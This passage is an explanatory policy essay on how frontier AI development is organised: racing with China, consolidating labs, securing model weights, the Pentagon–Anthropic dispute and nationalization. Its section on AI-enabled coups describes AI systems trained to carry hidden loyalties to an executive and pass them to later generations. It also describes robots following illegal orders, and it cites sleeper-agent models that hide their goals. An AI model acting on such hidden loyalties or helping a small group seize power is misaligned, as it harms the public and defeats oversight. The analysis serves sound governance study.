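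The answer probably depends on the danger. If the danger comes from published weights, the least careful developer determines the risk, because one bad release is enough. If it comes from the first AI that can overpower everyone else, the leader's caution matters most. When legislators write rules, the most careful developer can have more influence than the rest, as when other companies and then several governments borrowed from Anthropic's framework. A careful developer with a large lead can give up some of it to work on safety, but one that is level with its rivals can do little more than set an example and warn the public.

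### Would one Western project slow the race with China?

Suppose five equal contestants, four Western and one Chinese, all know one another's capabilities, with µ = 1 and enmity e = 0.5. The race model gives a 67% chance of disaster. If the four Western companies merged, the risk would fall to 42%. But if the merger alarmed the Chinese side and enmity doubled to 1, the risk would return to 67%, and the merger would not have made the race any safer.

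This calculation leaves out the larger lead that a merged project might have. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of Forethought explain that if all the Western companies pooled their chips, they could probably develop AI faster and pull further ahead of China. That might ease the pressure to race, because the United States could slow down later, when AI was advancing from human-level to far greater ability and safety work would be most valuable.

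Hadshar and Davidson give several reasons why a single American project might not increase the US lead over China. China might centralise its own development in response, perhaps faster and more efficiently than the US, so the lead could shrink. A single project would probably be more bureaucratic, and it might innovate less because fewer teams would be trying different ideas. China might also try to slow the project down, for instance by blockading Taiwan, or put more effort into stealing its model weights.

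A government that created the project to beat China would also find it politically hard to pause just because the project was ahead. Hadshar and Davidson's best guess is that consolidation would intensify the race, though they stress their uncertainty. They would change their minds if China turned out to have too few chips to compete, or if the United States managed the merger unusually well. The American lead is now only some months long, so any pause that relied on it would also have to be short.

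Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, make a stronger case against a national project to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual tasks. They assume, as those who want to race do, that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and put their own survival first. If so, China would see an American project as a threat to its existence, because the resulting AI might make China's nuclear deterrent useless. China would then have good reason to attack the data centres or chip factories before the project finished, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional weapons.

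Katzke and Futerman consider three ways the United States might avoid this danger. China might not realise what superintelligence could do, but then there would be no rival to race against. The project might stay secret, but that is unlikely when it needs so much electricity, equipment and staff. Or China might think it could win, but that implies a very close race with no time for safety. Better security isn't an easy solution either, because preventing China from keeping up by stealing the project's results would give it more reason to attack.

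They also dispute the common view that the race is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. They regard it as a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back as long as the other does too. In their illustration, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their table seems to print the last two numbers the wrong way round.)

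Let q be the probability that the other country holds back. On average, holding back is then worth 10q, and racing is worth 2q + (1 − q), or 1 + q. Holding back is better when q is more than 1/9, so a government would need to be only about 11% confident that its rival will hold back.

That result depends heavily on how bad winning would be. If racing alone were worth 9 instead of 2, a government would need to be more than 50% confident before it held back. If it were worth more than 10, racing would always be better and the prisoner's dilemma would return. The disagreement is therefore mostly about what would happen after a victory. People who want an American project, such as Aschenbrenner, think a democratic victory would be good, while Katzke and Futerman think the winner would probably face war, lose control of its AI or lose its democracy.

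Their argument also applies only if the military advantage arrives suddenly. If AI spreads gradually through many countries' economies and armies, China would have less reason to attack an American project, but the United States would also gain less from being first. Even if the advantage does arrive suddenly, a government may race out of fear rather than ambition. In one of Katzke and Futerman's examples, American officials see a 10% chance of losing control if they build superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if they don't. They go ahead because 10% is the smaller risk. Reliable inspections that cut the chance of China building it to below 10% would reverse the decision. A Western project set up to win the race would probably raise that chance.

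## Is one project easier to secure than several?

A developer's lead and its precautions are only useful while nobody else has its model weights. A thief who copies the weights gets a trained model without paying to train it. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, cited estimates that GPT-4 cost $78 million to train and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million, while running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens. The thief can also use the copy without the developer's restrictions or monitoring. The US Commerce Department's power to order Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 would not extend to a stolen copy held by a foreign intelligence service.

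If a model is stolen, a careful developer loses the lead that would have let it slow down, and the developer's safeguards don't restrain whoever holds the copy. A stolen chatbot may be out of date within a year, but a stolen model that can do AI research is more dangerous, because a thief with enough chips can use it to build the next one.

Developers can also lose part of their lead even if no one steals their weights. In September 2026 three US agencies said that six Chinese companies had used distillation on a large scale to extract abilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). A single project that sold access to its models would have the same problem. One that served only the government would mostly avoid it, but outsiders could no longer test its models as ordinary customers.

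### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, AI companies and the security industry. It then defined five levels of security for model weights according to the attackers that each level should stop:

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Independent layers of defence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | not specified |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | not specified |
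| 3 | Criminal syndicates, and insiders such as disgruntled employees | 2 |
| 4 | Leading state hacking groups in their standard operations, of which they can run over 100 a year | 4 |
| 5 | The most capable states in the handful of operations they care about most | 8 |

Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. RAND wrote in 2024 that level 5 was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community. A developer would have to keep its weights on a network completely cut off from the outside world, except where customers were using the model. Some of the necessary equipment did not yet exist. A draft of detailed requirements for this level, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, appeared in 2026.

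The experts largely agreed about levels 1 and 2 but not about the higher ones. Some thought the level 3 measures would be enough against everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. If the second group is right, consolidation would do little to keep weights from a state determined to get them, though it might still keep them from criminals.

### How secure are the leading developers now?

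OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the three leading developers, are probably at about level 3. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) recounts a Financial Times report of December 4, 2026 that security reviews had put both companies at or just below that level. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both, told the newspaper that neither fully meets level 3. Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems.

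The objection to the exact rating is fair, but Anthropic's own documents support the general conclusion. In an August 2026 risk report, the company described sophisticated insiders and state attackers using advanced techniques as "out of scope" for its current safeguards, and said that no frontier developer, including itself, was secure enough against them. In May 2025, Anthropic had already changed the security standard for its more capable models to no longer cover any sophisticated insiders. According to its record of changes, the standard had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state.

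Outsiders have also exposed weaknesses in these companies' security. In September 2026, researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, broke into OpenAI with the help of Anthropic's Claude (CBS News, *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model*, 2026). They were taking part in a bug-hunting programme, and the breach was the latest in a series, according to Rao's *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* (2026). Breaking into a company doesn't necessarily give an attacker its model weights. But RAND's levels depend on what attackers can do, so as AI makes small groups more capable, a company can drop a level even if its defences stay the same.

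Better security would also slow the companies down. Rosen told the Financial Times that they would have to isolate their systems from outside networks, control their suppliers more tightly and give fewer employees access (Mehta, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*). A company that does this alone gives its rivals an advantage. It also bears only part of the damage from a theft, so it has too little reason to pay to prevent one.

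### The case for a single project

A single project would have fewer security systems that could fail and perhaps fewer models to guard. Forethought expects it to have a larger security budget, and it could also use the government's own protection.

The rule for at least one of n also works over several years. If each developer has a yearly probability p of losing its weights, the chance of at least one theft in t years is

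1 − (1 − p)^(n × t)

If each developer has a 10% chance of a security breach each year, independent of the others, the chance that at least one of four developers is breached is 34% over one year and 72% over three. For one project with the same yearly chance, it is 10% over one year and 27% over three.

The least secure developer matters most. Suppose that three companies each have a 2% yearly risk and the fourth has a 20% risk. The chance of at least one theft is then 1 − (0.98^3 × 0.8), or about 25%. If the three careful companies made themselves perfectly secure, it would fall only to 20%, whereas bringing the fourth company down to 2% would reduce it to about 8%. The careful companies can't do this for the fourth, while a single project could apply its best practice everywhere. (A company well behind the frontier matters less, since a thief gains less from its model.)

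The four risks are not independent, because the companies share suppliers and interest the same attackers. If an attacker who could steal from one company could always steal from the others, the chance of at least one theft would be 10% with four companies, just as with one. The true figure is probably between 10% and 34%. One successful campaign could also take several companies' weights.

A state project might also be able to isolate its models more easily. RAND noted that commercial models usually have to be available online, which limits how far a company can cut them off. A project without customers would not have this limit. But isolating a model to protect it from theft also keeps out evaluators and inspectors, unless the law gives them access.

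### Would one project attract more attacks?

The calculation above assumes that a single project would face no more attacks than one company does now. Forethought doubts this because the project would be a more valuable target.

Suppose that attackers make ten attempts a year on each of four companies, and each attempt has a 1% chance of success. Each company then has about a 10% yearly risk of theft, and the chance of at least one theft is 1 − 0.99^40, or 33%. If the companies merged and attackers made all 40 attempts on the new project, the risk would still be 33%. If better security halved each attempt's chance of success to 0.5%, the risk would fall to 18%. Consolidation therefore makes theft less likely only if it reduces the number of attempts or makes each one harder.

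Consolidation might also alarm China into making a serious effort to steal the weights earlier, before the project had built its defences. An early theft might do less harm because the models would be less capable at that stage. But the models could become dangerous before the defences were ready, whether or not the companies merged.

Forethought concludes that it's unclear whether consolidation would make theft more or less likely overall. It expects a single project to help more against weak attackers than against China, which has the skill and a strong motive to keep trying. Several companies could get much of the same benefit by properly reaching level 3, which is meant to stop criminals and terrorist groups.

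### Does a larger staff mean more exposure?

Some security risks grow with the number of employees and buildings, regardless of how many projects there are. Forethought's researchers give a toy example in which a government project with 1,000 employees replaces three companies with 100 each. If each employee independently had a 0.01% chance of leaking something important in a year, the chance of at least one leak would rise from about 3% to about 10%.

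The example depends on the project being much larger than the companies it replaces. If a merger kept total staff and budget the same, exposure would probably fall, because the project could use one set of software instead of three and would have less to check. But governments that want to beat a rival tend to spend more, so the larger project is plausible.

The security of model weights depends more on how many people can access them than on how many people the developer employs. Some of RAND's experts insisted that a developer must drastically cut the number with access, for instance to a few dozen or fewer, while others thought that unnecessary or impractical. If each of the three companies gave 30 people access, 90 people would have it in total, whereas the government project could employ 1,000 people and still give access to only 30.

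Research methods are harder to confine. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, another RAND study, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out that know-how is spread across code, documents and people's memories, and someone can pass on part of it in a short conversation. The main defence they recommend is compartmentalization, dividing the work so that few people know all of it. Against the most capable states, a developer might also need isolated sites, intensive vetting and limits on travel and remote work, some of which could take years and require government support.

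These measures make oversight harder. An employee who knows only one part of the work may not recognise that the whole is dangerous, and one who does raise a warning will find fewer colleagues able to confirm it.

### Could a government protect several companies?

A government can help developers with security without owning or merging them. Rosen wants officials to share classified threat assessments and specialist expertise with them. One of the people behind RAND's levels went further in a follow-up essay for the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank. The essay argues that no existing facility can both make full use of frontier AI and defend it against the most capable states. It proposes that the US government help vet staff, run quarterly break-in exercises and build highly secure data centres at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. The government would own these centres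 and run them in partnership with companies.

Several developers could in principle use such centres while remaining competitors. They would be better protected, but a weakness in a shared centre could expose them all. The developers would also be less independent of the government, because it would control the buildings where they kept their most valuable property.

The government could instead require companies to protect themselves. After studying seven American security regimes in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, compared four approaches:

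| Approach | Who has to comply | Expected security |
|---|---|---|
| Standards enforced by the government | Every high-risk developer | High |
| Approval for federal use | Developers that want government business | Medium |
| Certification run by the industry | Developers that volunteer | Medium to low |
| Self-regulation with government help | No one | Low |

Only the first option covers every high-risk developer. Under it, a new body in the Commerce Department would inspect developers, have government testers try to break in, and suspend operations if necessary. This option would also cost the industry the most. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, supports mandatory requirements in general, saying the companies "should frankly be required to do a lot more."

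Critics answer that companies would still comply unevenly, and that thieves would go for the weakest. Evidence from Mitch and colleagues partly supports this. They found that security gaps were more frequent where a regime was poorly designed or carried out, for example because it lacked proper checks or penalties. In the earlier example with three companies at 2% and one at 20%, a rule would achieve almost nothing if the company at 20% ignored it.

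A regulator could forbid companies to train or run frontier models until they met a security standard. Strict rules would reduce the number of developers, because companies that could not afford to comply would drop out. That might be a reasonable compromise, because even two or three well-protected companies would preserve much of the benefit of comparing developers and give dissenters somewhere else to work.

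### Soviet spies in the Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project was closed and state-run, with armed guards, censored mail and strict compartmentalization, but the Soviet Union still obtained the design of the American plutonium bomb. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist at Los Alamos, handed over a detailed description in June 1945, before the first test. Theodore Hall, a physicist who was 19 when he began spying, and David Greenglass, an army machinist, also passed on information from the laboratory. The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, was a close copy of the American one.

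The United States learned about this much too late to react. Fuchs confessed in January 1950, the public learned about Hall only in the 1990s, and historians identified another Los Alamos spy, Oscar Seborer, in 2019. A leader that plans to use its lead for safety work may therefore lose it without knowing.

The Manhattan Project's secrecy was more effective against some of its overseers than against spies. Harry Truman, then a senator investigating wartime spending, agreed in 1943 to leave the project alone. He received a full briefing only after becoming president in April 1945. By then, Moscow had been getting reports from Los Alamos for months.

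Fuchs had started spying in 1941, while working on Britain's separate bomb programme, and came to the American project when the two countries pooled their efforts. A merger of AI companies could bring in spies in the same way. If each of four companies had a 10% chance of already employing a spy, the merged project would start with a 34% chance of having at least one, who might now have access to all four companies' work. The project could vet all staff again, but that would take time and would not catch every spy.

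The Manhattan Project's leaks do not show that several projects would have kept the secret better. There was no group of competing American bomb companies to compare it with, and Britain's smaller programme leaked too. Historians have identified only a handful of spies among the roughly 130,000 people who worked for the Manhattan Project at its peak, and Germany and Japan seem to have learned very little. The Soviet Union was a wartime ally, and several of the spies sympathised with communism, a motive that may be less common among AI researchers today.

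Bomb designs also differ from model weights. The Soviet Union still had to find uranium and build reactors, and historians often estimate that the spies saved it only a year or two. A thief with a copy of a model's weights can use it almost at once, given enough chips. But nobody can memorise a file of several terabytes, and RAND expects its size to make copying easier to notice. The information Fuchs passed on was closer to an AI developer's research methods than to its weights.

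Government secrecy has failed more recently too. RAND lists several US intelligence agencies among the organisations that suffered severe breaches despite investing heavily in security. Hastings-Woodhouse wants a government AGI project to have a detailed plan for what to do if someone steals the weights.

### What if the staff come from many countries?

An international project would have to trust other governments' vetting. The Americans admitted Fuchs to the Manhattan Project on British assurances. Britain's security service had a report that Fuchs was a communist, but it came from German officials under the Nazis, and the service gave it little weight. A project with ten member states would rely on ten such services, each with its own standards and with secrets it might not want to share.

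Partners who share work across borders and languages have to let more people see it. Urenco, the uranium-enrichment company founded by Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands, had this problem in the 1970s. A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who worked for one of its Dutch subcontractors, saw sensitive German centrifuge designs partly because his employer asked him to translate them into Dutch. He took what he had learned back to Pakistan, where it became the basis of the country's enrichment programme.

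Hiring only citizens of one country wouldn't solve the problem. Hall, Greenglass and Seborer were all born in the United States. Many researchers at American AI companies were born abroad, including in China, so a citizens-only project would lose some of its best staff, and some of them might go to work for a rival country.

In an international project, a member government might also steal the model weights. RAND warns that weights are much harder to protect in a country whose intelligence services are willing to use state power against organisations on its own soil. The host government could seize the data centre because it would control the surrounding territory, so some designs would divide encrypted weights among the member states. If China were a member, it would have less reason to steal from the project. But the other members would have to worry that China might copy the weights and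 leave, and China would have to worry that the United States might do the same.

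## How much power would a single project give to those who control it?

Good security keeps thieves away from a model, but it also lets only the people running the project decide how to use it. If there is just one project, those people may control the most capable AI in the country, and perhaps in the world. Hadshar and Davidson of Forethought consider this the main reason to be wary of consolidation.

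### What changes when the rivals disappear?

Hadshar and Davidson argue that with a single project, fewer people would have both the skill and a reason to expose malpractice, such as secretly biasing a model in its maker's favour. The project would also have less need to prove that its models served the public, because customers could not go elsewhere. It would have far more chips and researchers than any one company has now.

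Competition also gives companies a strong incentive to sell better models sooner, to more people and at lower prices. A single project could keep its best model to itself without losing customers to a rival. Hadshar and Davidson are considering systems much more capable than today's chatbots, and people who couldn't use them would become less powerful relative to the project.

A single project would also have closer ties to the government, so it could draw on the state's other resources, and the two would be less able to check each other.

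Good design could reduce all three effects. A law might let many companies adapt the project's models and compete to sell them. It might also require the project to publish what its models can do and how risky they are, and restrict its right to earn money, buy advertising, invest in the media or lobby politicians. Hadshar and Davidson think such rules would be less robust than competition because whoever is in power can reverse them. Under competition, a company that withholds a useful product loses business whether or not the government cares.

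How much a merger would concentrate power depends on what would happen without it. If one company was going to leave its rivals far behind anyway, a merger would concentrate power only a little further.

### Forethought's verdict

Hadshar and Davidson's best guess is that consolidation would be bad on balance because it would concentrate power. They are very uncertain about this, and they think nobody should be very confident that consolidation would be good. They list seven ways they might be wrong.

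With several developers instead of a single project, it may be impossible to secure them all well enough, and regulation may fail to restrain the race between them. Since Hadshar and Davidson published their analysis in December 2024, the evidence on both points has probably shifted in favour of a single project. Leading companies' security is still not good enough to stop state hackers, several companies have weakened their promises to pause, and federal testing before release is voluntary.

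Someone might design a single project with reliable protection against coups and a reliable way to sell advanced AI widely, though Hadshar and Davidson had seen no convincing plan for one. It might also be possible to achieve a good single project but only poor arrangements with several developers. They admit that this is hard to judge, because both approaches need a competent government, either to run the project or to regulate the companies.

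A fifth possibility is that China would not speed up much in response. The sixth is that other dangers outweigh the concentration of power. Hadshar and Davidson put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI (AI that pursues goals its makers didn't intend) below 10%, but note that many people put it higher. Someone who thinks the chance is 50%, and that a merger would halve it, could accept a good deal of concentrated power.

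Finally, consolidation may be inevitable, for example because training becomes too expensive for more than one developer. Hadshar and Davidson doubt this. If AI brings in revenue R and training a frontier model costs C, then k equal developers can each cover their costs as long as

R / k > C

If total revenue is $100 billion and each developer spends $30 billion on training, the market can support three developers. Price competition would reduce revenue, so the number might be lower, but a second developer would become unprofitable only if each developer's costs exceeded half of total revenue. High costs therefore suggest fewer developers, but not necessarily only one.

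Hadshar and Davidson also think the difference between good and bad versions of each arrangement matters more than the number of projects. A well-run single project with real checks might be safer than several badly regulated companies.

### How AI could help a small group seize power

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) considers how a leader with concentrated power might use AI to stage a coup. Even dictators need soldiers and civil servants to carry out their orders, and these people can refuse. AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons design, strategy and hacking could remove this limit. The report describes three risk factors.

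One source of power is an AI workforce loyal to one leader. Suppose an army replaces soldiers with robots during an international crisis. The robots' makers train them to obey both the law and the head of state, but nobody settles what they should do when the two conflict. Some robots may then follow an illegal order that human soldiers would have refused.

The second is hidden loyalty. A chief executive could tell the AI systems that do the company's research to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to the executive. Each generation could pass this loyalty on to the next, and eventually to robots bought by an army. No other person would need to know. The idea has some experimental support, since researchers have built "sleeper agents", models that hide their real goals until they have a chance to act on them.

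The third is exclusive access. A few people at the top of a company or government might keep the strongest models for themselves, perhaps on security grounds. Forethought estimates that by 2030 a company could run millions or even billions of copies of a system as capable as a person. A small group could use them to design weapons, break into military systems or find weaknesses in the constitution, while no one else had anything comparable.

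Having several developers helps most with the risk that one group gets exclusive access to advanced AI. If three companies have similar models, none has abilities that the others lack, and each has to sell its models to keep up. This protection would weaken if AI began to automate AI research, since the leader might then pull far ahead.

Plurality also helps against hidden loyalties, because rivals have the expertise to find them. But an army might not let them examine its robots.

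Having several developers helps least when the leader who wants obedient AI systems is also the customer. A president could demand the same obedience from every developer. In that case, having several makes a difference only if some of them refuse and the government cannot force them to comply.

### Why buy military AI from several suppliers?

Forethought recommends that governments buy military AI from several independent providers and never let one person direct enough of it to stage a coup. It also advises them to centralise AI development only if this is necessary to reduce other risks, and to protect any single project against coups from the start.

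Some simple arithmetic shows when buying from several suppliers works. Suppose that each supplier has a 10% chance of having sold systems with a hidden loyalty, independently of the others. An army can buy everything from one supplier or a quarter from each of four. The chance that disloyal systems make up a given share of its force is then:

| Share of the force that is disloyal | One supplier | Four suppliers |
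|---|---|---|
| At least a quarter | 10% | 34% |
| At least half | 10% | 5% |
| At least three quarters | 10% | 0.4% |
| All of it | 10% | 0.01% |

Having four suppliers rather than one makes a small betrayal more likely but a large one much less likely. Whether that makes a coup less likely depends on how large a betrayal a coup requires. History is not very reassuring here. Forethought notes that a few battalions have sometimes been enough when the plotters could stop other forces from intervening.

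The table overstates the risk of using four suppliers in one way, since systems from two corrupt companies would probably be loyal to different people and might even fight each other. But it understates the risk if one person can corrupt all four suppliers at once, as a head of state might. The army would then be no safer than with one supplier.

Forethought considers the risk of a coup significantly higher with a single project but still serious with several, because company executives and senior officials could misuse their positions either way. Some of its other recommendations, such as auditing models for hidden loyalties and applying security rules to senior executives, would be useful however many projects there are.

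### The Pentagon's demand and Anthropic's refusal

In 2026 the Pentagon tried to make an AI supplier remove its limits on military use, and the supplier refused. The dispute is the best real test so far of what several developers can do about state power.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's terms allowed uses such as offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance and an agreement worth up to $200 million while these bans were in force.

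In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon asked for the right to put Claude to "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough to kill without human control, and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance AI would make possible. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

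Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said the Pentagon had many other vendors that had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage or subvert military systems. Or he might treat the company as essential to national security and use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

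Anthropic refused on February 26. About an hour before the deadline the next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced the supply-chain label and barred the military's contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to defence. Within hours OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon. In a memo to staff that The Information reportedly obtained, Amodei dismissed the safeguards in that deal as "safety theater".

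Employees of two rival companies, Google and OpenAI, had tried to prevent this. In an open letter, they urged their companies to refuse the same two uses and warned that the Pentagon was counting on each company's fear that another would give in. Later, 38 people from major AI companies told the California court that the government's actions would discourage debate among those who best understood the technology. Employees of OpenAI and Google also filed a brief in Washington, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

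### What did the courts decide?

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's actions in March and ruled against them in August. Lin found that officials had unlawfully punished Anthropic for publicly criticising them. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody fully understands. The Pentagon had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during a military operation, but nobody disputed that the company could not reach, change or shut down a model once the military had installed it.

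Officials' conduct also weakened their case. On March 4, a day after the formal designation, the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, told Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a contract. According to news reports cited in the ruling, the National Security Agency and NASA had started using Anthropic's newer model, Mythos, by April.

In April, however, the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the second designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. That designation rested on a 2018 law about the security of government purchasing. MeriTalk reported then that the company could still work with civilian agencies but had lost its Pentagon business. On September 25 the court upheld the designation by two to one (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

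Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the court's majority held that the 2018 law covers a supplier that shapes its product so that it won't do something the government wants, whatever the supplier's motives. Anthropic had no remote switch, but it could train its restrictions into each new version of Claude, and the Pentagon could not keep using old versions forever. The majority also thought the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions.

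The third judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, called the designation "a spectacular overreach" at a hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. In her dissent, she warned that Anthropic's replacement would face the same choice between agreeing to the Pentagon's demands and becoming a national security threat. If that is right, the ruling weakens one of the main benefits of having several developers, because the government could use the label against each developer that refused until all the remaining suppliers offered the same terms.

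On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider the panel's decision. A bipartisan group of 17 former officials supported the request, warning of a threat to all defence contractors (Vincent (2026), in *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight*). The court had not ruled on the request by November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case because it had reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work.

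### What difference did the rivals make?

Both sides of the debate over consolidation can cite this case. Anthropic refused a customer as powerful as the Pentagon and stayed in business because it had many others. It could also argue its case in public and sue, so voters learned what the Pentagon wanted and two courts examined the government's reasons. In a government-run project, officials could have settled the same question in an internal memo. Staff who objected could have resigned or complained through official channels, but the agency itself would have had no free-speech rights to assert against the president.

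The refusal was expensive, though. Anthropic told the court that the full set of measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue, and more than a hundred business customers contacted it, worried about the dispute. The government's lawyers replied that the company was still speaking freely and that its valuation had risen. Lin attributed this to the court order that had blocked the measures. So Anthropic's independence depended on a judge as well as its customers, and a smaller company might not have lasted until the ruling.

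But the Pentagon still had access to advanced AI after Anthropic's refusal. By September, Michael said, the military had moved about 90% of the affected classified work to other suppliers, and some users preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT or found xAI's Grok much faster (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

The government needs only one willing supplier, so its chances improve with more developers. If each of four developers has a 50% chance of accepting a demand, independently of the others, the chance that at least one accepts is 94%, compared with 50% for a single private developer. Having several developers therefore makes it easier for one to refuse, but a refusal is less likely to stop the government. The employees' letter was an attempt to change this. If the companies had all made the same decision, the government's chance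 would have fallen to 50%.

A single private developer would not necessarily have been a stronger barrier to the Pentagon. With no rival developer to turn to, the Pentagon would have had more reason to carry out its threat to use the Defense Production Act. Once OpenAI had agreed to a deal, the Pentagon could punish Anthropic without taking control of it.

Replacing a supplier also takes time, even when it has rivals. Michael admitted that the Pentagon had been wrong to depend on one model, and said it now wanted several. The move away from Claude took about seven months. A government with contracts at four companies could drop one much faster, so the policy Forethought recommends to prevent coups would also make each supplier's refusal less effective. Forethought would probably accept that drawback, because a leader planning a coup would still need the remaining suppliers to cooperate.

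### Are private companies any more accountable?

Critics of plurality object that power is already dangerously concentrated in a few companies, whose leaders nobody elected. Hegseth said that the president and the American people would decide the fate of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, made a more careful version of this argument for the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank. Thayer agreed that the phrase "national security" should not prevent courts from reviewing the government's decisions, but thought Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when a supplier controls how it may lawfully use essential technology.

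This argument has some merit. Michael said Anthropic had offered to make exceptions to its two bans if the Pentagon phoned for permission when it needed one. Under that arrangement, executives answerable mainly to their investors could have decided in the middle of a crisis whether the military could go ahead. Anthropic agreed that the government makes military decisions, and Lin found no evidence that the company had sought a role in operations beyond its usage policy. But companies can change their minds, as Anthropic did about its promise to pause, so the public can't rely on their restrictions to last.

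Supporters of a public project argue that it could be accountable to voters. Congress could control its budget and question its managers under oath, courts could review its decisions, and voters could replace the president who directed it. Nobody outside a private company has comparable control over its chief executive. In an international project, voting rules could also limit what the leading state could do alone.

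These checks are real, but in the most dangerous scenario a leader uses AI to escape them. *AI-Enabled Coups* lists heads of state among those most likely to attempt this, alongside company executives and military officials. A public project would take the technology away from the executives and could give the head of state much more of it. Hadshar and Davidson ask what would stop a single project from ignoring its checks once it had enormous power. Congress's control of the budget, for example, is a much weaker check on a project that can sell its services and replace its staff with AI. This is presumably one reason to restrict the project's right to earn money. Any such limits would have to be in effect before the project's models became that capable.

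The objection about unelected executives is also a reason for legislators to settle these questions themselves. The dispute was heated partly because "all lawful uses" is only as restrictive as the law, and Anthropic thought the law on surveillance was out of date. If Congress banned the mass surveillance that worried Anthropic, "all lawful uses" would no longer include it. Suppliers would not need their own ban, and the same limit would apply to a company, a public project and the Pentagon. Someone would still have to check whether the government was obeying the law, which is harder when the only people who can see how it uses AI also work for it.

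## What would nationalizing AI development involve?

Nationalization means that a government takes ownership or direct command of frontier development. A government can also gain a good deal of control over companies without going that far, and the US government tried several weaker measures in 2026. People often call all of these nationalization, but most of them leave the number of developers unchanged:

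| Form of control, weakest first | What the government can do | Effect on the number of independent developers |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting duties | Learn about training plans and test results | None |
| Access before release | Test models itself | None |
| Security rules | Tell developers how to protect their models | Some may drop out because they can't afford to comply |
| Power over release | Stop or delay a model | None directly, but it can help one company at another's expense |
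| Equity stakes | Vote as a shareholder and perhaps appoint directors | Same number of companies, but less independent ones |
| Command under the Defense Production Act | Direct companies' work or take over their supply of chips | None, or a fall to one |
| Ownership | Run the companies | Depends on whether the government merges them |

### From reporting to early access

In October 2023 President Biden issued an executive order that used the Defense Production Act to make developers tell the government when they planned to train a model with more than 10^26 calculations, and then share the results of their safety tests. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the order did not require them to run any particular test. President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

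The Trump administration returned to the idea in 2026, but made it voluntary. On May 5 it announced that several developers had agreed to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation see their models before release, according to the accounting firm EY. Trump was due to sign a broader executive order on May 21 but postponed it, reportedly after calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and technology executives (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). The earlier draft asked for 90 days of access, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026), while the version Trump signed on June 2 asks for up to 30 days.

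The official text, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), has the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decide which models qualify, based on classified tests of hacking ability. A model that could help someone build a bioweapon but was poor at hacking would apparently fall outside the scheme. The order also rules out using the scheme to create mandatory licences.

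None of this reduces the number of developers. It also lets officials run the same tests on rival models, so they can compare the models better than any outsider can from published documents.

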